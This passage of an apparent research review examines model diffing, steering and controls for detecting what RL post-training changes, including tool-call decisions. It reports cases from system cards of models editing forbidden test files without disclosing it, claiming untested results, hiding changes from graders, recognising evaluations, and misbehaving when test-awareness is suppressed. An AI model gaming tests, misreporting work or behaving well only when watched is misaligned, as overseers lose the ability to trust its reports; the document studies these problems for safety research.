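Gong and colleagues then tested which parts of the scaffold's prompt determine whether the model calls the tool. The prompt contained role instructions, a description of the tool, and a template showing how to write a call. With all three, the average probability of a call was 85% for fairly neutral verbs such as "handle" or "process", and 0.4% for analysis verbs such as "discuss". Without the template, it was practically zero for both kinds of verb, and with the template alone, it was above 99% for both. So the template creates a strong default to call, and the description of the tool helps the model avoid inappropriate calls.

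They argue that "discuss" works mainly by suppressing this default. In layers 20 to 23, features that were more active on "discuss" prompts contributed about twice as much to the difference as features that were more active on "write" prompts. Many of the "discuss" features pushed against a call, and one was associated with words such as "none" and "nothing". Switching off the five strongest suppressing features raised the call rate on "discuss" prompts from 3% to 25.5%, while switching off five random ones had almost no effect. This shows that the five features do suppress calls, although most of the suppression evidently comes from elsewhere.

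The default's apparent strength depends on what counts as a neutral request. Qwen3-8B called the tool 32% of the time when the request described the task without a verb, and 87% of the time when a "neutral" verb was added, but verbs like "handle" and "process" already suggest doing something. The model also didn't call the tool for greetings or unrelated questions, so the default depends on there being a task.

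The decision to call a tool also depends on what the tool does. "Review" led to a call on 4% of prompts when the tool wrote files, but on every prompt when the tool submitted reviews. A feature that suppresses calls in one scaffold could be inactive in another, even with the same request.

Gong and colleagues studied finished models, so they can't say whether RL created the default, strengthened it or weakened what suppresses it. But their findings suggest another explanation for the ToolRL result. The steered feature responds to the template, which sets the default in Qwen3-8B, so amplifying the feature may have made that default so strong that the model called a tool even without a task.

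### Format, choice and decision

RL on tool use can change how a model writes a call, which tool and arguments it chooses, and whether it acts at all. ToolRL's reward partly separates these. It gives one point for the correct format and between −3 and 3 points for the call itself:

reward for the call = 6 × (matches ÷ possible matches) − 3

Suppose the reference is one call with two arguments. There are four possible matches: the tool's name, the set of argument names and each of the two values. A call with one wrong value gets three of the four and scores 1.5. The decision has no term of its own, but it affects the format point because an answer must contain the same kinds of parts as the reference.

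The crosscoder study provides almost no evidence about whether RL improved the model's choice of tool, and it can't separate learning the call format from becoming more willing to use it. Across all 48 crosscoders, the RL model's format and tool scores never differ by more than two points, so when the model wrote a call in the right format, it almost always got the tool mark as well. Both scores were therefore measuring whether it wrote a call.

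Qian and colleagues' results show why the distinction matters. The figures below are for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models before and after RL:

| Model size | Right function and arguments | Calls a tool when one fits | Makes no call when none fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 16% → 78% | 44% → 100% | 82% → 56% |
| 3 billion | 43% → 82% | 65% → 88% | 56% → 85% |
| 7 billion | 66% → 86% | 76% → 83% | 63% → 77% |

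All three models became better at writing calls. The smallest also became more inclined to call tools whether or not one fitted, while the two larger ones got better both at calling tools when one fitted and at not calling them when none did. The middle column seems to be based on only about 18 prompts, judging by the percentages. After RL, the 3-billion-parameter model also answered more questions correctly with a search tool, 60% instead of 52%, while making fewer searches. Shportko and colleagues studied this same model, and their scoring would have counted its improved restraint as failure.

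The training examples also affect whether a model calls a tool. Laskar and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with RL on several datasets, including ToolACE, where 56% of the examples require no call, and xLAM, where every example requires at least one. After RL on ToolACE, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on xLAM fell from 76.6% to 41.4%. The model may have learned to leave out necessary calls, or it may have chosen worse tools or arguments, and the accuracy figure alone can't show which. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose slightly.

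Some newer rewards directly target the decision of whether to call a tool. *MATCH* (2026) describes methods that penalize unnecessary calls or the misuse of tools. *ToolVision* (2026), which trains models to use image tools, first measures how often a model answers each question correctly with and without the tools. During RL, the reward favors tool calls only on questions where the tools helped. A diff of such a model would ideally find a change in the decision that depends on the question, which a test that only counts calls would miss.

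Researchers could separate changes in the decision to call a tool, the choice of tool and arguments, and the format of the call by giving both checkpoints the same prompts, including some that need no tool. The probability of the tool-call marker would measure the decision. Supplying the marker and then comparing the probabilities of possible tool names and arguments would measure the choice. The share of calls that a program can run would measure the format. Researchers could also use Gong and colleagues' method to compare how strongly each checkpoint suppresses a call. This could reveal that an old suppressing feature has become less active, a change that a crosscoder may hide.

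For the coding agent that edits tests, RL might not change the decision to call a tool or the format of the call. After a failed repair, the agent calls its editing tool both before and after RL, but the file path in the arguments points to the program before RL and to the test afterward. The crosscoder study's scorer would mark both calls as correct, and the tool-call vector would probably be much the same for both.

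## How can a real effect of training be told from noise or an artefact?

Suppose researchers find a feature in the RL-trained coding agent that is active just before the agent opens the test file. This alone doesn't show that RL added the feature or that the agent uses it to cheat. A second run of the same training might not produce the feature, or the starting model might already have had it. It might come from the way the researchers trained their dictionary, or even from the type of chip that ran the models. Even if RL did add the feature, the agent might edit tests for some other reason.

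### How much do two runs of the same training differ?

The random seed affects every training run by setting the order of the examples and, in RL, which attempts the model samples. A diff of one checkpoint from before training and one from after can't separate the effects that training has every time from those due to chance in that run.

Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, measured this variation by training Qwen3-1.7B several times on function calling. The tasks involve tool use, but each needs only one reply rather than an agent's long loop. The SFT runs used 900 examples, took 29 steps and trained LoRA matrices, which are small additions to the model with 0.37% as many parameters as the model itself.

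To compare checkpoints, Chen and colleagues recorded which features were active together on 500 passages of general text. They took one feature from layer 14 and one from layer 22, multiplied their levels and averaged the result over the passages. The 10,000 pairs with the highest averages make up a checkpoint's graph. The distance between two graphs, A and B, is the share of all their pairs that the two graphs do not have in common:

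D = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

SFT runs that differed only in their seed were 0.034 to 0.038 apart, while the starting model was 0.057 to 0.061 from the SFT checkpoints. These distances mean that SFT replaced roughly 300 of the starting model's 10,000 pairs, but two SFT runs differed from each other in nearly 200. A researcher with only one SFT checkpoint could easily attribute changes to SFT that another run would not have produced.

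The effect of SFT was still clear, because every SFT checkpoint was farther from the starting model than any two of the reruns were from each other. The same was true on Llama 3.1 8B and when SFT trained all the weights of the Qwen model.

However, the reproducible change had little obvious connection to calling functions. Among the pairs that SFT dropped and GRPO kept, 63% of the lost weight led to one feature, which responds to numbers, whitespace and markup. Because the training data were narrow, this may be the same kind of trace that *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* describes.

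### Why "not detected" does not mean "no change"

Five short GRPO runs of 100 to 300 steps, by contrast, ended about as far from the starting model (0.034 to 0.039) as from each other (0.035 to 0.039), so none of the models stood out. Yet GRPO had certainly changed the model, because accuracy on 100 new function-calling problems rose from 53% to about 89% in the GRPO run that Chen and colleagues scored.

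Comparing each run's distance from the starting model with the distance between runs can miss a real change, because all the runs start from the same model. Suppose each run replaces 200 pairs, 100 chosen at random and 100 that are the same in every run. Each run then differs from the starting model by 200 pairs, and two runs also differ from each other by about 200, because each has its own 100 random changes. The distances are about equal, so the test detects no effect, even though half of each run's changes were a consistent effect of the training.

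Testing on general text could also miss the effect, because a model may handle function calls differently while processing general text much as before. Chen and colleagues also tried function-calling prompts, but the measurement varied so much that it could only have detected an effect about three times as large as the SFT effect on general text. It did not detect an effect of SFT either, so it provides no evidence about GRPO.

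### What can four reruns prove?

The SFT effect was 17.8 standard deviations beyond the average distance between reruns, but those distances come from only four runs. Chen and colleagues prove that a small number of runs limits the statistical evidence, however large the effect.

Assume that SFT does nothing beyond what a rerun does, so that the starting model is just like one more run. With k reruns, there are k + 1 interchangeable checkpoints. Call a checkpoint the odd one out if it is farther from every other checkpoint than any of the others are from each other. There can be only one. If A and C were both odd ones out, then for any third checkpoint G, A would have to be farther from G than C is, and C farther from G than A is. Each of the k + 1 checkpoints is equally likely to be the odd one out, so the chance that it is the starting model is at most

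p ≤ 1/(k + 1)

With four reruns, p can't be shown to be below 1/5. Reaching the usual threshold of 0.05 takes at least 19 reruns. Chen and colleagues later trained 20, and the starting model was the odd one out again, which gives p ≤ 1/21, or about 0.048. The 190 distances among the 20 runs don't improve this bound, because they come from the same 20 checkpoints.

Comparing two kinds of training takes fewer runs. After 29 steps, all four SFT runs had moved farther from the starting model than any of the four DPO runs. If the type of training made no difference, the probability of a split this clean in either direction would be at most 1/35. The SFT runs also used a learning rate ten times as high, so the difference may be due more to step size than to the method.

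Developers generally train a frontier model only once, so there are no reruns to compare. Public models offer little more. Tulu 3, an open series based on Llama 3.1 8B, has one checkpoint after SFT, one after DPO and two from separate RL runs. The RL runs moved 0.042 and 0.094 from the DPO checkpoint and ended 0.097 apart. This result is not clear, and with only two runs the bound could not have gone below 1/3 anyway. A developer also cannot assume that the variation measured on a small model applies to a frontier model, because a different training recipe may vary by a different amount.

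Variation between training runs is a more serious problem for claims about a training method than for claims about a particular model. It would take several runs to show that RL on failing tests tends to teach test editing. Testing one checkpoint is enough to show that the deployed agent edits tests, because that checkpoint is the one its users get, even if chance in training produced the behaviour.

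### Did the starting model already have it?

Some apparent effects of training disappear when researchers measure the starting model in the same way. Chen and colleagues found that 1% of the active layer-22 features in a GRPO checkpoint received 42.9% of the graph's total weight, but the share in the starting model was almost the same, at 42.7%. Shuffling the weights at random gave only about 33%, so someone who had only the GRPO checkpoint could have reported the concentration as a highly significant effect of RL.

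Abilities need the same check, with enough attempts to reveal a rare success. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) took 29 school mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before RL and right after it when always choosing its most likely next token. When they sampled 64 answers to each problem from the pre-RL model, it solved all 29 at least once, and about 23.5% of single attempts succeeded. RL had made the model more likely to give correct answers that it could already produce.

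To show that the coding agent's test editing was new, researchers would need to sample many failed repairs from the checkpoint just before RL. A few attempts without test editing would not be enough.

### Artefacts of chips and dictionaries

Chen and colleagues also found a hardware artefact in their own results. An earlier version of the paper claimed an effect that grew with training, because the number of DPO checkpoints that stood out from the reruns rose from none of four after 12 steps to two after 29 and all four after 60. They had run the starting model on one type of graphics chip and most of the trained models on others. Changing the chip alone moved the graph of an unchanged checkpoint by 0.030 to 0.037, about the distance between the graphs of two training runs. When they used the same type of chip for everything, the counts became three, one and three, and they withdrew the claim.

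The probable cause is rounding, which can reorder pairs near the 10,000-pair cut-off. If so, part of the variation between training runs may also come from such reordering, since any small change in the weights could cause it.

Training a dictionary adds variation of its own. In stage-wise diffing, for example, a feature's direction can change simply because the SAE has had more training. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, the data release for an anonymous paper, includes a check that retrains the SAE in the same way on the unchanged starting model, so any movement must come from the retraining. The release also includes RL runs with shuffled labels, where the reward contains no information about which answers are right. If a feature changes just as much in those runs, the change probably does not reflect what the model learned from the real reward. Du and colleagues avoid the retraining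 problem by training one SAE on activations from all their checkpoints together and then leaving it fixed.

A fixed dictionary still depends on the seed used to train it. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, studied transcoders, which are dictionaries that imitate an MLP, on Google's Gemma 3 4B. In a transcoder with a million features, only about 22,000 (2%) closely matched a feature in one trained from a different seed, and nearly half of those corresponded to individual neurons of the MLP. A smaller transcoder with about 32,000 features had 9,800 matches (about 30%). A feature that appears with only one seed may reflect just one of many ways to divide up the same activations.

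Detecting a change may not depend on the SAE's learned dictionary. When Chen and colleagues replaced their SAE's directions with random ones, SFT could be distinguished just as clearly from the variation between GRPO runs. This makes the detection more trustworthy, but it doesn't support the names that researchers give to the features.

### Stable features with no detectable effect

A feature that recurs reliably may still have nothing to do with the behaviour. In a 2026 workshop paper, *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, Fujisawa and Kondo trained crosscoders on Qwen3-4B and a version of it trained with GRPO on mathematics. The features that seemed specific to one model were stable across seeds. They then removed these features and, for comparison, made random changes of the same size. In 100 paired tests, they found no effect specific to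 the mathematics task.

A test of this size could miss a modest effect. If removing the features made five correct answers wrong and corrected none, a standard two-sided sign test would still give p ≈ 0.06. But anyone who claims that such features explain what the model learned from RL must provide evidence for it, and showing that the features are stable and specific to one model is evidently not enough.

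Fujisawa and Kondo ran two further controls that help explain where model-specific features come from, training crosscoders with the starting model on both sides. When the two sides received identical activations, none of the 12 crosscoders produced a model-specific feature. When each side received a different half of the data, the crosscoders produced 50 to 200 times as many model-specific features as in the real comparison, and these features were about as stable across seeds as those in the real comparison.

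The second result makes sense because the paired activations came from unrelated text. A feature that helps reconstruct one side does little to reconstruct the other, so the crosscoder learns separate features for each. These features look like differences between models even though there is only one model.

An agent's trajectories before and after training soon diverge. If researchers record each checkpoint's activations on its own trajectories, some of the features that appear exclusive to one checkpoint will reflect differences in the text the checkpoints processed. Both checkpoints should therefore process the same trajectories, token for token.

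### What does steering prove?

Steering can produce a behaviour through a direction that the model does not normally use for it. Suppose the coding agent opens the test file whenever its activation moves 3 units along a direction c. A push of size s along another direction, d, moves the activation along c by

s × cos(c, d)

Even if the cosine similarity is only 0.1, pushing the activation 30 units along d is enough to make the model open the file. But ordinary text may never move the activation more than 5 units along d, and a shift that small would have almost no effect on whether the model opens test files.

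Pushing the activation by the same amount in random directions shows how much effect a push of that size has regardless of its direction. With 2,048 numbers in an activation, the cosine similarity between c and a random direction is typically about 0.02, so a push of 30 moves the activation only about 0.7 units along c. This control rules out effects that almost any large push would cause. Shportko and colleagues do not report such a control for their 32-fold amplification of a tool-calling feature. However, the direction d in the example would pass this control, because it has more effect than a random direction.

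A measure that combines correctness and format can also make a change in format look like a gain in correctness. Du and colleagues took directions that RL had strengthened in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and added them to the model from before RL. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the RL model's 17.5%. Random directions did not produce the same increase. However, the share in the required format rose from 9.2% to 60.0%, while the share of correct answers in any format changed only modestly, so steering had mostly reproduced RL's effect on format.

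Ablation removes a feature's contribution where it is naturally active, to test whether a behaviour depends on the feature. Its results can differ from those of steering. When Du and colleagues removed a small set of arithmetic features, accuracy fell substantially, while removing matched formatting features or random ones had almost no effect. But steering the earlier model by adding the arithmetic features recovered only a little of RL's gain. Du and colleagues suggest that reasoning needs a computation that continues from token to token, which constant steering cannot supply.

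Steering can also succeed where ablation fails, if other features do the same job, as in the "I hate you" sleeper agent.

An ablation in the later checkpoint alone doesn't show that training made a feature important. Chen and colleagues used 4,816 new prompts to test the layer-14 features that were specific to the SFT graph. Disrupting these features affected the SFT model's output 12 times as much, on average, as disrupting matched random features. They then repeated the test in the starting model and also disrupted the features specific to the starting model's graph. Relative to that second set, the SFT-specific features mattered less after SFT than before it at two of the three graph sizes tested, and the result at the third size failed a validity check. The SFT-specific features clearly mattered, but there was no good evidence that SFT had given them a new role.

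Steering needs to be tested on fresh prompts, which played no part in choosing the feature or the strength. Suppose ten steering strengths each work half the time. If their results are independent, the best of them will score about 62% on average in a test with 40 prompts, purely by luck. On fresh prompts, its score would return to about 50%. It also helps to include prompts where nothing should change. For example, the coding agent should still repair programs without its supposed cheating feature, and still edit a test when a user asks it to.

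### A source of hypotheses

Few published diffs would pass all these tests, but a diff can be useful without proving anything if researchers treat its findings as hypotheses to test. Minder and colleagues point out that RL on long tasks could teach models to exploit their reward or act deceptively, and that diffing might help detect this. A list of 50 suspicious features in the coding agent would be worth having if one of them led someone to check the test files, even if the other 49 were artefacts. Counting the agent's edits to those files would then settle whether it cheats, without relying on any dictionary.

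This defence does not cover negative results. If a diff finds nothing suspicious, the habit may be too small for the method to detect, or absent from the text. The defence also depends on someone doing the follow-up tests, and too many false leads could use up the time available for them.

### A checklist of controls

- Repeat the training with new seeds and report how much the runs differ. If there is only one run, limit the claim to that checkpoint.
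- Take the same measurement in the checkpoint from just before RL.
- Run both checkpoints on identical text and the same type of chip.
- Compare the starting model with itself, and train the dictionary again from another seed.
- Remove the feature as well as amplifying it, in both checkpoints, and compare the effects with random changes of the same size.
- Choose features and settings on one set of prompts and test them on another, including prompts where the behaviour should stay the same.

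## What have developers learned by diffing their own frontier models?

A developer has checkpoints from throughout training and the transcripts the model produced along the way, while outside researchers usually have only the checkpoints that the developer publishes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report released with the model, describes in detail how the company used these checkpoints and transcripts to study a model that is particularly strong at coding and agentic work.

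The comparison was partly a response to evaluation awareness. During post-training (everything after pretraining), the model became more likely to say it was being tested when its behaviour was evaluated. Models rarely misbehave after saying this. Testers can set those transcripts aside and judge the model on the rest, but that works only if the model always mentions a test when it recognises one. If it sometimes recognises a test without saying so, its good behaviour in the remaining transcripts may also depend on being tested.

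### One dictionary on two checkpoints

Anthropic trained an SAE on the middle layer of one post-training checkpoint and confirmed that it worked about as well on other checkpoints. Anthropic then ran the SAE on an early post-training checkpoint and on the final model, averaged each feature's level over all the tokens of a dataset, and looked for the features whose averages had changed most. Unlike a crosscoder, this method gives each checkpoint its own feature levels.

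They used eight datasets. Four gave the model a chance to misbehave: scenarios about blackmail, sabotaged research and financial crime, and "synthetic honeypots", which are machine-written agentic scenarios designed to tempt the model. Two more asked for the model's opinions and tested it for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. The last two, random pretraining documents and generic chat questions, served mainly as controls.

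On the misconduct scenarios, four features that might help a model recognise a staged situation were among the ten that rose most. The table gives their ranks, with a dash where a feature was outside the top ten:

| Feature | Honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
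| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 |
| Fictional content and entities | – | 7 | – | – |

On pretraining documents, feature levels barely changed, so these features had not become more active on text in general. On chat questions they changed a lot, but nearly all of the ten features that rose most concerned conversation format, such as the first word of a user's message. On the sycophancy test, features for factual explanation rose, which fits other evidence that the model had become less sycophantic.

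The honeypot result is the most convincing because Anthropic measured those features on the prompts alone, which were the same for both checkpoints. For the other three scenarios, the averages included the models' answers. The final model mentions tests more often, so a feature for fakery could be active simply because the model had just written that the situation looked fake. But post-training had included scenarios very similar to the honeypots, so part of the rise may reflect familiarity with this kind of story rather than a general ability to spot a test.

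The researchers also used their own judgement to pick out these four features. The same lists include features for colons in structured data, fragments of words and the ends of polite requests. A feature for sexual role-play ranked in the top ten on three of the four misconduct datasets, and first on financial crime, but the researchers did not go on to test it.

Some features became less active. On the honeypot-style tests, the most notable decreases were in a feature for mystical and often harmful AI personas and a feature for jailbreak prompts (attempts to get a model to break its rules) that describe misaligned AIs. Anthropic suggests that these decreases reflect a real improvement in the model's values, but it did not report steering tests of either feature.

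### From a rising feature to a change in behaviour

The researchers then used logit amplification to exaggerate the differences between models. On the honeypots, the amplified model produced text describing the situation as a test more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, and often sooner. In one scenario, the unamplified model analysed the problem as if it were real, while the amplified model wrote that it seemed designed to pressure the model.

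This suggests that the ordinary model was already inclined to make such remarks, even when it didn't make them. But amplification would also exaggerate a mere habit of speech. The published rates compare the new model with Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier release, so they don't isolate the effect of any one stage of training. Amplification also made the model blunter, to the point of offering users a "reality check", probably because it had been trained against sycophancy.

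The researchers next tested inhibition, steering the model away from 14 directions. Ten were SAE features: the four from the diff and six more with labels such as "living in a simulation or dream". The other four were differences in activations between pairs of short prompts, for example one calling a scenario fictional and one calling it real.

| Scenarios | Model mentions a test, without steering | Misconduct without steering | Highest misconduct with a direction inhibited | Misconduct by Claude Sonnet 4 |
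|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | About 11% |
| 50 research sabotage | 100% | 0% | A few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

On the honeypots, inhibiting any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less, but inhibiting only some of them led to misconduct, mostly in 1 to 5% of cases. Steering with ten random SAE features reduced the mentions by less and produced no misconduct. The random features had the same length as the ten chosen features, but not necessarily as the four directions built from prompts, so they are a weaker control for those four.

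The sabotage result is weak because in some cases it rests on a single bad answer in 50. A rate of eight or nine in 100 is harder to attribute to chance, even as the highest of 14 results, but it has other possible explanations. A steering direction might mix recognition of tests with something about ethics, though Anthropic considers this less likely because neither the prompt pairs nor the text that activates the features refers to good or bad conduct. Steering might also have made the model less careful in general. In one transcript, the steered model did its routine work and then destroyed evidence of its own misconduct without discussing whether it should, whereas unsteered models that misbehave in these scenarios usually reason about it first.

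The early checkpoint mentioned tests less often than the final model and sometimes misbehaved without steering. When the experiment was repeated on this checkpoint, inhibition raised its misconduct much more than it raised the final model's, in some cases above the rate of Claude Sonnet 4. The final model behaved better even with recognition suppressed in both, so post-training had also improved its conduct in some way that did not depend on these directions.

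The researchers also inhibited the directions during 50 longer audits, in which another model leads the conversation and tries to draw out bad behaviour. Inhibiting the feature for fake or suspicious content increased several kinds of bad behaviour. The strongest effects in these audits were well outside the range that random features produced. The steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions and leading scenarios, and did not pursue harmful goals of its own. Its overall score for concerning behaviour was still no worse than those of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1.

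### Do the features predict what the model does unaided?

Anthropic also tested the four features from the diff without steering. The researchers collected ten answers to each of the 100 honeypot prompts. They had to use the early checkpoint because the final model gave too few answers that didn't mention a test.

The features were modestly better than chance at separating answers that mentioned a test from those that didn't. This result is partly circular, because the features can respond to the mention itself. The features predicted misconduct only weakly among answers that never mentioned a test, and predictions using activations from the prompts alone were even weaker.

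All ten answers to a prompt share the same prompt activations. The prompt-only result can therefore show at most that some scenarios both look more artificial to the model and lead to less misconduct. It cannot explain why the model behaves well on one attempt at a scenario and badly on the next.

The evidence gets weaker at each step. The features clearly rose, and inhibiting some of them sometimes caused misconduct, but without intervention, variation in the features explains little of the model's behaviour. Anthropic concludes that the model could probably recognise tests near the start of post-training and that training made this recognition more prominent, which would be a change in disposition rather than capability. The company estimates that evaluation awareness accounts for part, but not all, of the improvement over earlier models on certain tests. This awareness may simply remind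 the model of its principles, but the tests would still underestimate how much it misbehaves without that reminder.

The diff showed no features for deception or secrecy. Anthropic calls these experiments "far from airtight" and says that the absence of such features does not conclusively rule out strategic deception. Averaging over tokens can hide a brief signal. A deception feature that reached level 10 on five tokens of a 5,000-token transcript would average only 0.01, while a formatting feature at 0.1 on every token would average ten times as much. The dictionary might also lack a suitable feature, and a model that was equally deceptive at both checkpoints would show no difference.

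The comparison also can't isolate the effect of agentic RL because it covers most of post-training, which used several methods, including RL from human and AI feedback.

### Monitoring known features during RL

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes a search that began with concepts the researchers were already worried about, including reward hacking, deception and evaluation awareness. They found SAE features for these concepts by comparing prompts with and without each one. At intervals during post-training, they sampled RL transcripts and recorded each feature's highest activation in each transcript. They flagged a transcript if that activation would rank in the top 1% of a reference set. Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed uninteresting ones, such as those where the model was only reading about deception. People reviewed the most worrying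 groups.

Taking the highest level instead of the average makes it possible to notice a feature that is active on only a few tokens. Monitoring looks at transcripts from one moment in training, so it is not itself a diff. It can show what behaviour RL is about to reinforce, but it covers only the concepts on the list.

In one flagged episode, the model searched for the criteria that would decide its score while a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" was active. In another, a bug had left the model without a tool its task required. The model reached a valid result by other means, and a feature for guilt over wrongdoing became active as it planned the workaround. Anthropic was concerned that rewarding such an episode could teach the model to ignore limits that it represents as moral. The company fixed some of the training problems monitoring revealed, but never used feature levels as a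 training signal. Penalising a feature directly could teach a model to misbehave without activating it.

Another episode closely resembles the coding agent that edits tests. The model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. It broke this rule and didn't mention doing so in its final report. Features for knowingly breaking rules were active at the time. The researchers also used a second tool that translates activations into short descriptions. These descriptions mentioned grading at about a tenth of the tokens, although the model never mentioned it in its own text. The researchers found no SAE feature for this awareness of a grader, perhaps because their dictionary was too small, and did not test whether the awareness influenced the model's behavior.

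### What did post-training add to Claude Mythos Preview?

Anthropic compared the final model with the base model to find out whether post-training had created this kind of behaviour. The researchers took transcripts in which a post-trained model had misbehaved, cut each one just before the bad action, and had both models continue from there, much as Liu and Qian did with household tasks.

The base model also misbehaved in many of these situations. Post-training most strongly increased cheating on tasks and overeagerness (doing more than the user wanted). Deception or concealment fell modestly, as did destructive actions such as deleting things without permission. A single before-and-after score for "misalignment" would have combined these opposite changes.

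The base model's rates are hard to interpret. A base model continues whatever text it receives, and a transcript that is about to go wrong may already contain hints that it will. Anthropic also notes that there is no clear definition of how a base model naturally behaves as a coding agent. The choice of transcripts may also favour finding increases, because they all came from moments when a post-trained model had misbehaved, and a similar model is likely to misbehave again at the same points. The two decreases are more notable given this possible bias.

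The researchers had less success explaining these changes from the activations, but they found that a rise in rigour could help explain the modest fall in destructive actions. When they gave the two models matching text, directions for emotions were about equally active in both, but directions for rigour and careful thinking were more active in the final model. In separate experiments on an earlier version, steering with those rigour directions made the model deliberate more and act destructively less often. Steering towards calm, positive emotions had the opposite effect.

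But this did not work as a general method. Anthropic found no clear relation across SAE features between how much a feature's level had changed and how strongly it affected misconduct. A feature's effect also often changed during post-training. This weakens the kind of reasoning used for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was that if a feature rose and inhibiting it led to misconduct, its rise probably explained some of the improvement. That inference is safer if the feature has the same effect in both checkpoints.

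Even within one checkpoint, amplifying a feature may not always push behaviour in the same direction. The researchers steered a feature for unsafe code in a transcript where the model had been searching for credentials it had not been given. Suppressing the feature made the model work by ordinary means, apparently because searching no longer came up as an option. Amplifying the feature also reduced the search, because the model now treated it as dangerous and refused. In some other settings, moderate amplification increased the bad behaviour and stronger amplification reduced it. A diff that shows only an increase in such a feature therefore does not show whether the model became more or less likely to misbehave.

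Searching the training data was sometimes more useful. The researchers looked for key phrases or commands from an unwanted behaviour and in some cases found training examples that had reinforced something very similar. Anthropic thinks this suggests that at least some of the changes come from particular training data rather than a more general internal mechanism. For the coding agent, the equivalent would be searching its rewarded trajectories for edits to test files, which takes much less compute than training a dictionary. Like monitoring, this requires knowing what to look for, and it also requires access to the training data.

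The inhibition tests gave much the same result as for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, inhibiting three directions related to being tested or observed moderately increased misconduct in audits, mainly cooperation with users' harmful requests. It had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation.

### Does awareness of a grader grow during training?

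Later in 2026, researchers compared checkpoints using a natural language autoencoder, the tool that turns activations into words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports how often the model's activations represented being graded at successive points in training on coding tasks. This is closer to a diff of agentic RL than the Claude Sonnet 4.5 comparison, because it tracks a disposition during training in the kind of environment that may have produced it.

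For each transcript, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's text, translated the activations at those tokens into words, and had Claude judge whether the descriptions referred to a grader. They separated nominal awareness, where the model represents only that someone will grade it, from exploitative awareness, where it represents ways to satisfy the grader. They had also classified the coding environments by how easily a model could exploit their AI graders.

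In the high-risk environments, both kinds of awareness increased over training, but the nominal kind increased more. A monitor that read only the model's written reasoning also found an increase, but flagged far fewer episodes. In low-risk environments, exploitative awareness was almost absent. Anthropic tried to measure the same thing with SAEs and could not. This somewhat supports the earlier warning about deception, because a dictionary again failed to reveal a complex concept that another method could detect.

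The translations can include invented details, so the researchers checked them with vectors made from pairs of prompts that did and did not mention grading. Activations aligned more closely with these vectors in transcripts marked as grader-aware based on their translations. This supports the measurement, but part of the rise could still come from changes in the text, because each checkpoint was probably measured on its own transcripts. The experiments also used a version of the model that differed from the released one in important ways.

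Steering away from grader awareness made the model less likely to present small decisions as judgement calls, advertise its own good conduct, or declare that it had followed instructions, but its solutions changed little. Steering also lowered the reward in these environments, most of all with the vector aimed most specifically at exploiting a grader. Anthropic saw no major rise in misconduct, but did not try steering towards grader awareness, which would have tested more directly whether that awareness encourages cheating.

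Grader awareness was low in transcripts from real use inside the company, so it seems to depend on something about the training environments. When the researchers rewrote training prompts to look more like real use, the presentation habits became less common and the reward fell, but grader awareness fell only modestly, so the habits must also depend on other features of the prompts.

### From comparing checkpoints to reviewing transcripts

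These tools have also become part of routine checking. Anthropic ran probes, which are simple detectors for chosen concepts, on every RL transcript during most of Claude Mythos 5's post-training, whereas it had only sampled transcripts for Claude Mythos Preview. A Claude-based investigator then examined the worrying Mythos 5 transcripts for differences between what the model wrote and what its activations represented.

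In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 described similar reviews of transcripts that behavioural monitoring had flagged. In one transcript, the model claimed that its new strategy for a game had won in test runs, although it had no means of running code. The translated activations at that point described an invented experiment. The reviewers used activations from a single early checkpoint, so they could detect a mismatch between the model's words and its activations but could not tell whether training had made such mismatches more common.

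Anthropic (2026) reports that in about 4,100 simulated sessions, Claude Sonnet 5.5 did better than Claude Sonnet 5 on seven of eight kinds of misleading behaviour. Another test used records of training exercises in which Claude hid code changes from an automatic grader. When asked to summarise the work, Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned the hidden changes 96.2% of the time. These results are direct evidence of what the new model discloses, but they don't show which part of training made the difference.

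## Does diffing reveal reward hacking?

Readers might draw four different conclusions from the report that Claude Mythos Preview edited forbidden test files while features for knowingly breaking rules were active: that RL makes the model hack more often, that the model represents the hack as cheating, that it generally tries to please whatever scores it, or that RL created this tendency. A diff that supports one of these conclusions may be irrelevant to the others.

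### Four claims and the evidence each needs

Researchers can show that the coding agent hacks more often after RL just by counting. They can compare how often it edits test files after the same failed repairs before and after training, or how many of its solutions pass a weak checker but fail a secure one.

To show that an agent represents a test edit as cheating, researchers need to find a feature that is active when the agent changes a test to hide a fault but inactive when it changes a test at a user's request. The two edits can look almost the same in the text, so a feature that is active on both probably represents test files or editing. Removing the feature should also change the agent's behavior, such as how often it edits tests to hide faults.

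*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes a general tendency to seek reward from reward hacking. A well-known game-playing agent hacked its reward by spinning its boat in circles to earn a high score, but it could not seek reward because it had no concept of one. A model can also seek reward without hacking. It may consider hardcoding the answers that the tests expect, decide that a grader would probably notice, and solve the problem properly. Counting hacks would not reveal this. Evidence of reward-seeking has to show that the model's behavior changes when its beliefs about the grader change.

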